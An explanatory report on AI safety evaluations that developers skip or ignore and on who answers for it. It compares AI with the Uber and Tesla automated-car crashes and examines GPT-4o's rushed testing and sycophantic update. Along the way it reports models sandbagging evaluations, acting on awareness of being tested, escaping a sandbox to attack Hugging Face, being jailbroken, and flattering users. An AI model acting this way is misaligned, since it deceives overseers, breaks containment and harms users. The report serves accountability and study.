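# AI safety and security evaluations that developers skip or ignore, and who answers for it

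## What safety and security evaluations are for, and how they get skipped

Safety and security evaluations are tests that developers, and sometimes outsiders, run on AI systems before and during release. A safety evaluation tests what harm a system can do or help with, and how it behaves. A security evaluation tests whether an attacker can break the system or the protections around it, or whether the system can escape the computing environment meant to contain it. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They use the results of these evaluations to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops a system from doing harm, such as a trained refusal, a filter, monitoring or a limit on access.

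In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic concedes that when it calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Such claims therefore depend heavily on the quality of the tests. The developer usually also runs the tests, judges the results and chooses what to publish, so a skipped or ignored test can easily go unnoticed.

### What a test can establish

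Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail, and change their attack as they learn how it responds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts this adaptability as a key advantage. It also warns that a red team's failure to find problems doesn't show that the risk is low, because testers with few resources or limited access often miss bugs.

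A test can show that a model has a capability more conclusively than it can show that the model lacks it. If a model breaks into a practice network once, it can do so, even if it fails a hundred times afterwards. If it fails the test, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it one bare prompt and no tools, or given up after an afternoon. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, therefore matters a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts an observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, that models which fail a bare test often succeed with better prompting and tools. One developer's rules, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promise enough elicitation to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot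 yet rule out a given harmful capability.

A high score can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues note that models sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts, which inflates the result. Finding a capability is evidence of danger, often strong evidence, but how much danger depends on who gets the model and what obstacles they face.

Unlike a bridge or a drug, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. But the effect of recognising a test is hard to predict. *How we measure alignment*, from OpenAI, describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to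 shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post about these figures, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of which way those choices moved or how far.

Testing can still be useful, but every result needs two questions that Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, borrows from scientific journal clubs: what did the testers actually measure, and what claims does that support?

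### One evaluation from start to finish

A developer first chooses a risk to test for, such as chemical weapons, often by threat modelling, which means working out how somebody might use the model's help to cause harm. It then builds tasks to test for that risk. Making real nerve agents would be too dangerous, so testers use substitutes such as exam questions or planning exercises.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by the research organisation FAR.AI, works through a small example with four models that are now old. FAR.AI, unlike the models' developers, could not test them without safeguards. Its researchers instead used WMDP-Chem, a set of questions that test hazardous chemistry knowledge but are mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody building a weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

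| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | under 15% |

The next step is to compare the result with a threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen safeguards or halt. FAR.AI's researchers set their thresholds at 60% of answers correct and 20% of requests complied with, and acknowledged that both numbers were arbitrary. GPT-4o exceeds both. o1 scores about as high on chemistry but refuses most requests, so by these thresholds OpenAI could offer it through servers it controls, provided that nobody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or retrains it to comply.

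A developer sets its thresholds in its safety framework, the written rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do at each result. The rules typically take an if-then form. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make a weapon, then the developer will add security, monitoring and limits on use. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a "High" capability requires safeguards and security controls, and a "Critical" capability requires OpenAI to halt further development until those controls and safeguards meet a stricter standard. Frameworks typically give no explicit number for how much risk is too much.

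Deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold takes judgement. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could help experts with dangerous biology, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

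In the last step, the developer publishes the tests and their results, usually in a document released with the model called a system card, or by some developers a model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, covers the model's capabilities, the strength of its safeguards, its honesty and its conduct when it works with little supervision. A developer can publish scores without justifying the release. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on LessWrong, companies usually don't explain why they think their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

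Developers also repeat the sequence well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review between research and employee use, and another before public access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation even earlier, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).

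### Before and after safeguards

The chemistry score and the compliance rate measure different things. Results from before safeguards are added show how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, which can happen when someone steals the weights, retrains the model, or uses a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets around refusals). Results from after safeguards are added show whether the product available to users resists deliberate misuse.

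Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and tests of its safeguards cannot replace each other. If a model looks harmless only because it is weak, the developer has learned nothing about whether its safeguards would contain a stronger successor. A model may also refuse every dangerous request in a test while outsiders do not know what it would produce if those refusals failed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, evaluated both the capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. AISI found it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI also found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside red-teamers had confirmed this, but AISI could not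 properly test the final configuration. The capability result still held after the fix, but the safeguard result applied to a version that OpenAI had since changed, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the jailbreak was fixed.

### Six ways the process fails

A developer can go wrong at any step, from the choice of risk to the published card.

1. It runs no test for a risk that it had reason to examine.

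2. It shortens the test. The number of attack rounds, the tools and the instructions all affect what red-teamers find, so less testing makes "nothing found" worth less. Bengio and colleagues point to a motive: a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

3. It runs the test and keeps the result unpublished. The developer may know all it needs to, but nobody else can check. Some secrecy is defensible, since details can help an attacker. From outside, however, an unpublished test looks exactly like a missing one, and a vague sentence in a system card is not much better.

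4. It overrules the result, or the staff who brought it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, took this possibility seriously enough in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) to recommend that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body.

5. It reinterprets the rule. Here the test and its result both stand, but the developer reads its framework in a way that requires less. Thresholds written in words leave plenty of room for this. A developer can also rewrite the rule in the open, which at least lets others see the change: the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line.

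6. It runs the test unsafely. Evaluators often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the guardrails of the public product, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains. Containment then depends heavily on the sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the model away from the outside world. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of one and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. OpenAI has since written that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

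### Skipping and ignoring

Developers who skip an evaluation learn nothing from it, while those who ignore one learn the result and set it aside. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between failing to detect a capability and putting other priorities ahead of an accurate result. It also describes a less clear case in between, where people have the result but misunderstand it.

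Not running a test is skipping, and overruling a result is ignoring if the result was sound. Shortening a test is partial skipping, because the developer learns less than it should. When a developer runs a test but doesn't publish the results, whether it ignored them depends on what it did with them. Reinterpreting a rule is often a better-argued form of ignoring, though rules can be ambiguous.

Unsafe testing could be careless or knowing, and a pending lawsuit depends partly on which it was. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of its agents escaping the test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Only ignoring the signs would mean that OpenAI knew about them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered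 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

Ignoring an evaluation's findings usually draws more blame than skipping the evaluation. Someone who knows of a danger can avoid it or warn others, so going ahead anyway is a choice. Someone who never looked may be careless, but has not chosen the harm in the same sense. A written warning also makes the charge easier to prove.

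A developer that skips a test because it fears the result deserves little leniency. Applying the rule too simply would let developers protect themselves by not testing. Warnings can also be wrong. A developer that investigates an alarming result, finds that the task was broken and records its reasons has taken the evidence seriously, even if the tester still disagrees.

### Who can call a developer to account

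The first check is inside the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions on whether protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Staff can object, and if that fails, they can leave and speak publicly. David Robinson, who had led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in 2026 and publicly called the company's approach to safety reactive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

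Customers can switch to a competitor or sue over a broken contract, but most know only what the developer publishes. Outside testers see more, on terms the developer sets. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with staff from four organisations. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the arrangement over time. Even a tester with full access can only report its findings, unless the developer has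 agreed to be bound by them.

A regulator can make companies meet the legal duties it has authority to enforce, and a court can award damages or order a company to change. In the California case, Bonta is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices and for the profits from what he calls its risky conduct.

How far a developer can be compelled depends on whether it made a voluntary commitment or has a binding duty. A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law required, such as the pledge by 16 developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. A binding duty comes from a law, a contract or a court order, and somebody can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act imposes such duties, as does California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. The line between the two is not fixed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but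 it guides developers in meeting the binding Act. SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks, which developers first wrote voluntarily. A public promise can also become grounds for a lawsuit. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's case includes the claim that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive.

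## Uber and Tesla: what happened after crashes of automated cars

Investigators and courts have dealt with automated cars for longer than with chatbots, and their work on two fatal crashes is mostly complete. In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors cleared the company and charged the woman in the driver's seat. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a woman in Key Largo, Florida. A jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, and Tesla has appealed.

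Uber's prototype did all the driving on routes the company had mapped, while an employee watched. Tesla's Autopilot helps with steering and speed, but the driver remains responsible for the car throughout.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's sensors and software was approaching her at 44 mph, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the approach from the car's records. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

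| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Kept going |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Kept going |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Kept going |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and along the next lane | Kept going |
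| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Kept going |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detected an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

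The sensors detected Herzberg early and reported no fault, but the software mishandled the data. Every time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path as if she had only just appeared. Several seconds of positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road. The software also assigned each type of object a likely goal, but it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement alone if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

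Uber's engineers had also restricted emergency braking. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held back braking for a second while it checked whether the hazard was real, without alerting the operator. If the car could still avoid the crash after that second, it braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the speed of a collision. Uber told the NTSB that it held back braking because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no hazard.

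The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo both said that the two sets of radar would probably interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so those figures probably overstate the system's performance. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and was running both systems together.

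### What Uber's safety risk assessment lacked

Each of these decisions had a technical reason, and each left more of the work to the person in the driver's seat. Someone at Uber needed to assess their combined effect, but the NTSB found that the company's self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

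Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. The company's cars had driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times. Uber had the information but no process that required anybody to ask how the software would respond to jaywalkers, so the case doesn't quite fit either skipping an evaluation or ignoring one.

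Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road and the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave the logging to the driver, on a simplified tablet, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. People familiar with the company told reporters that some employees had warned managers that a lone operator would struggle to stay alert. An Uber spokesman said the second person had been there to collect data, not for safety. But the NTSB found that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do.

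Supervisors could have used the cameras inside the cars to check whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely looked at the recordings. From those they did review, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Nine of the operators lost their jobs and nine got more training. The NTSB found no sign that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

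The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails, and it increases as the machine becomes more reliable. Uber should have expected it, because the research that the NTSB reviewed had found it in air traffic control, aviation and shipping. The board also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

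### Why the driver faced charges and the company did not

The prosecutor in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, handed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of earlier work with Uber. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, described that conflict in a letter of 4 March 2019. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year’s self-driving car death*. That finding removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision about Vasquez, according to GearBrain's *Uber not criminally liable for self-driving car death, say Arizona prosecutors*.

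A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

The evidence against Vasquez was simple. Police had called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). She had broken a company rule, Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video, and a camera had recorded where she was looking. The NTSB later calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

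A case against Uber would have had to connect many decisions by many people, few of which broke any rule. Federal standards did not require automatic emergency braking, so switching it off was legal. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state asked only that somebody, inside the car or elsewhere, be able to direct it if necessary. Federal regulators invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or grade them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The board recommended making the assessments compulsory. It published its full findings about Uber's safety culture eight months after Polk had cleared the company.

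None of this makes the charge against Vasquez wrong, since she had one main task and was not doing it. But Uber had designed the task, cut the staff who shared it and seldom checked how people performed it, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

### What the NTSB asked of Tesla

Tesla had an official warning before the Key Largo crash. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB concluded that the driver had been inattentive and had relied too much on the automation. In 2017 it recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict driver assistance to the conditions it was designed for, so that a system meant for motorways, for example, would not operate on roads with cross traffic. It also recommended that they develop better ways to sense whether a driver was paying attention and to alert one who wasn't.

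The NTSB cannot order a manufacturer to do anything. By late 2019 most of the six manufacturers had replied with their plans. In February 2020 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, complained publicly that Tesla was the only one that had not replied.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides died and Angulo was severely injured. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's estate, who also sued Tesla in federal court in Miami.

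In a product liability case of this kind, plaintiffs have to prove that the product was defective, in its design or its warnings, and that the defect was a cause of the injury, though not necessarily the only one. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) summarises the plaintiffs' argument that defects in the car led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was. Tesla's own publicity therefore became evidence. The company objected to the jury hearing Elon Musk's claims about Autopilot, but the judge rejected the objection. Electrek (2026), a trade site openly critical of Tesla on this point, thought the judge was right.

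Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the Model S had no defect. In a statement after the verdict, it accused the plaintiffs of blaming the car and said the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*).

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and put the larger share on McGee. According to CBT News, it awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for the two to divide. The compensation figures appear to be Tesla's 33% share of the loss, which would mean the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek.

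In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had offered no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 November 2026, it was still urging that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The award stands for now, but Tesla may still get it reduced or overturned.

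### How a disregarded warning can lead to punitive damages

Compensatory damages pay for what the victims lost. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish the defendant and deter others. American courts generally reserve them for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, such as going ahead despite a known and serious danger.

A plaintiff who wants punitive damages has to show what the defendant knew. A written warning sets a date after which the company can't call the danger unforeseeable. If the warning also proposed a remedy, the plaintiff can ask why the company didn't adopt it. But the warning has to be about the same danger that caused the crash, and it must have reached people who could act on it.

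The NTSB's 2017 recommendations fit this pattern well. They concerned drivers who trusted Autopilot too much, proposed remedies, and reached Tesla more than a year before the crash. Jurors don't publish their reasoning, so we can't conclude that the $200 million was a penalty for ignoring the NTSB. Federal law bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a suit for damages over that accident, so Herzberg's family could not have read the board's findings on Uber's safety culture to a jury.

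The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal of the punitive damages award, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, and points out that the jury blamed mainly the driver. The second point is weaker than it looks, because shares of fault reflect how much each party contributed to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved. A company can behave very recklessly and still be a minor cause of a death.

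The objection to the size of the award is stronger. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say is the limit under Florida law. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese account of their brief, reports both requests. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation is about $128 million, well below the $200 million awarded in punitive damages. Three times the whole loss is about $387 million, which would leave the award within the limit. If the court applies the limit, about $72 million may depend on which figure it multiplies.

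Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce object to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's summary of their brief (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). If they win, a manufacturer of cars or other products could defend itself by showing that its competitors were no more careful. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that punitive damages reward companies for building safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

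### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Nobody disputes that Uber's car killed Herzberg, and engineers could test explanations of why by replaying the car's approach with other software or with Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Causation is harder to prove in the ChatGPT lawsuits that involve a death, even where a developer plainly skipped a test, because harm from a chatbot usually depends on a person's decision. The defendant can say that the user would have acted the same way without the product. Rerunning the conversation on a safer model would show what that model would have written, but not how the user would have acted.

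The comparison is also weak on access to evidence. The NTSB obtained Uber's sensor data, videos and internal records, and published its findings whether or not they suited the company. No such body routinely investigates chatbot developers, so private plaintiffs have to obtain the evidence themselves. The Tesla case suggests that this can be difficult. Tesla said that it did not have certain crash evidence, and after the plaintiffs produced it, the company said that it had made an honest mistake. Chatbot cases have one advantage, which is that a saved conversation can record exactly what the product told the user, but it doesn't show which tests the developer ran beforehand or who read the results.

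The human drivers each took much of the blame, because Vasquez was paid to watch the road and McGee was legally required to. A chatbot user has no comparable duty to supervise the bot, and may be a child or the person who gets hurt. A developer can still point to misuse or to its terms of service, but it has no equivalent of a driver to hold responsible. In the attack on Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI, the systems were running in the developer's own test, so there is even less room to blame a user.

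As AI agents take over longer tasks and developers ask people to approve what the agents do, more people may end up in much the same position as Vasquez, watching a system that is nearly always right. A developer that counts human approval as a safeguard needs evidence that the humans are still paying attention. Uber filmed its operators to check this but rarely watched the recordings.

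## GPT-4o: a week of testing in 2024, and testers overruled in 2025

The families who blame ChatGPT for a death have built much of their case on one model, GPT-4o. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, after squeezing the catastrophic-risk tests that its rules called for into about a week. In April 2025 OpenAI sent out an update to the model that some of its own testers thought felt wrong. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered people, a fault OpenAI had no test for.

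### The week before the launch

In 2023 OpenAI joined other AI companies in a voluntary pledge to the White House to test new models for safety before release. It then wrote the Preparedness Framework for catastrophic risks, meaning events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was the first big model the framework applied to.

Members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests, three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post for a July 2024 story, which the Sun Journal in Maine republished. The three stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new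 protocol as an afterthought.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed to the Post that the tests took a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but he thought a week was enough. His team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Even so, he said, the team concluded afterwards that it should not do this again.

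Nobody disputes that testing took a week, only whether a week was enough. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, because it meant that a bad result would not necessarily have delayed the launch. But the plan depended on testers finding a problem within the week and on somebody recognising it as serious. The Safety Advisory Group, which had to judge the results, also had limited time, as the preparedness team had warned it. People who expect a model to pass can easily approve a borderline result without examining it closely.

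Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later in July five US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking how the company would honour its public safety commitments and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release, which no law required. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Post that outsiders had no meaningful assurance that companies faithfully followed their own policies.

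### From months to days

Held had said that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported the opposite, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of that report, staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, and OpenAI was putting fewer resources into reducing the risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One current tester said that this was the time for more caution. When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

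The number of days spent testing is a rough measure of how well a company tests. Automated tests run quickly, and a practiced team can do in a week what once took a month. But red-teamers still need time to learn how a model responds, and someone still has to read and think about the results. The Financial Times' sources complained about thoroughness as well as time, which makes it less likely that OpenAI had just become more efficient.

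### How the flattering update got through

Two weeks after that report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it noticeably more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The company explained the mistake a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's account is frank, but the testers have not published their own.

To make such an update, OpenAI first trains the model further on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial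 by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined update then went through the company's usual checks.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
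| Expert testing | How the model feels to experienced staff who spend time talking to it | Some testers said that it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small number of users try the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Whether the model flatters users or agrees too readily | OpenAI had no such test in its release process |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the release process. No one had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

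A few experts had a bad feeling about the update, but its scores were good. OpenAI considered whether to hold it back, then released it, citing positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first note on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

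### Why approval outweighed the worry

The A/B test could not distinguish a better model from a more flattering one, because people give a thumbs-up to answers that help them and often to answers that please them. OpenAI had also just trained the model on thumbs-up data, so a rise in approval was to be expected whether or not the update improved the model.

The testers, by contrast, had no number to compare with an approval rate. They described the model as "slightly off" without naming a particular harm. OpenAI's process made their case harder, because the results that could block a launch came mostly from tests of malicious use, and a fault in the model's personality was not formally a reason to stop. If there had been a sycophancy test, their concern might have shown up as a bad score, which the company could have weighed against the approval rate.

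OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week while staff worked out what the testers were noticing. It expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't plan to announce it, so few users would have missed it. Still, OpenAI had some reason to go ahead, because experts differ in taste and a company that halted a release whenever one of them felt uneasy would release very little.

OpenAI called the decision "the wrong call" and promised changes. It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good. Volunteers would get some updates first, and the notes for even small updates would explain known limitations. OpenAI would also give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, though it did not give testers a veto.

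### Raine v. OpenAI and the other families

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. MLex's case summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists claims of strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product however careful it was, so its testing matters mainly as evidence. Hasty testing can itself be the careless conduct alleged in a negligence claim.

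According to the complaint, ChatGPT had become Adam's "confidant and therapist". His parents say OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports.

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* also addresses the hurried launch. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, other families alleged in complaints filed in November 2025 that Altman learned of Google's plan to unveil its Gemini model on 14 May 2024, ordered OpenAI to launch a day earlier, and so cut months of planned safety testing to one week. The Post's reporting supports the claims that testing lasted one week and that there was pressure to meet a fixed date. It remains an allegation that OpenAI had planned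 months of tests and gave them up to beat Google.

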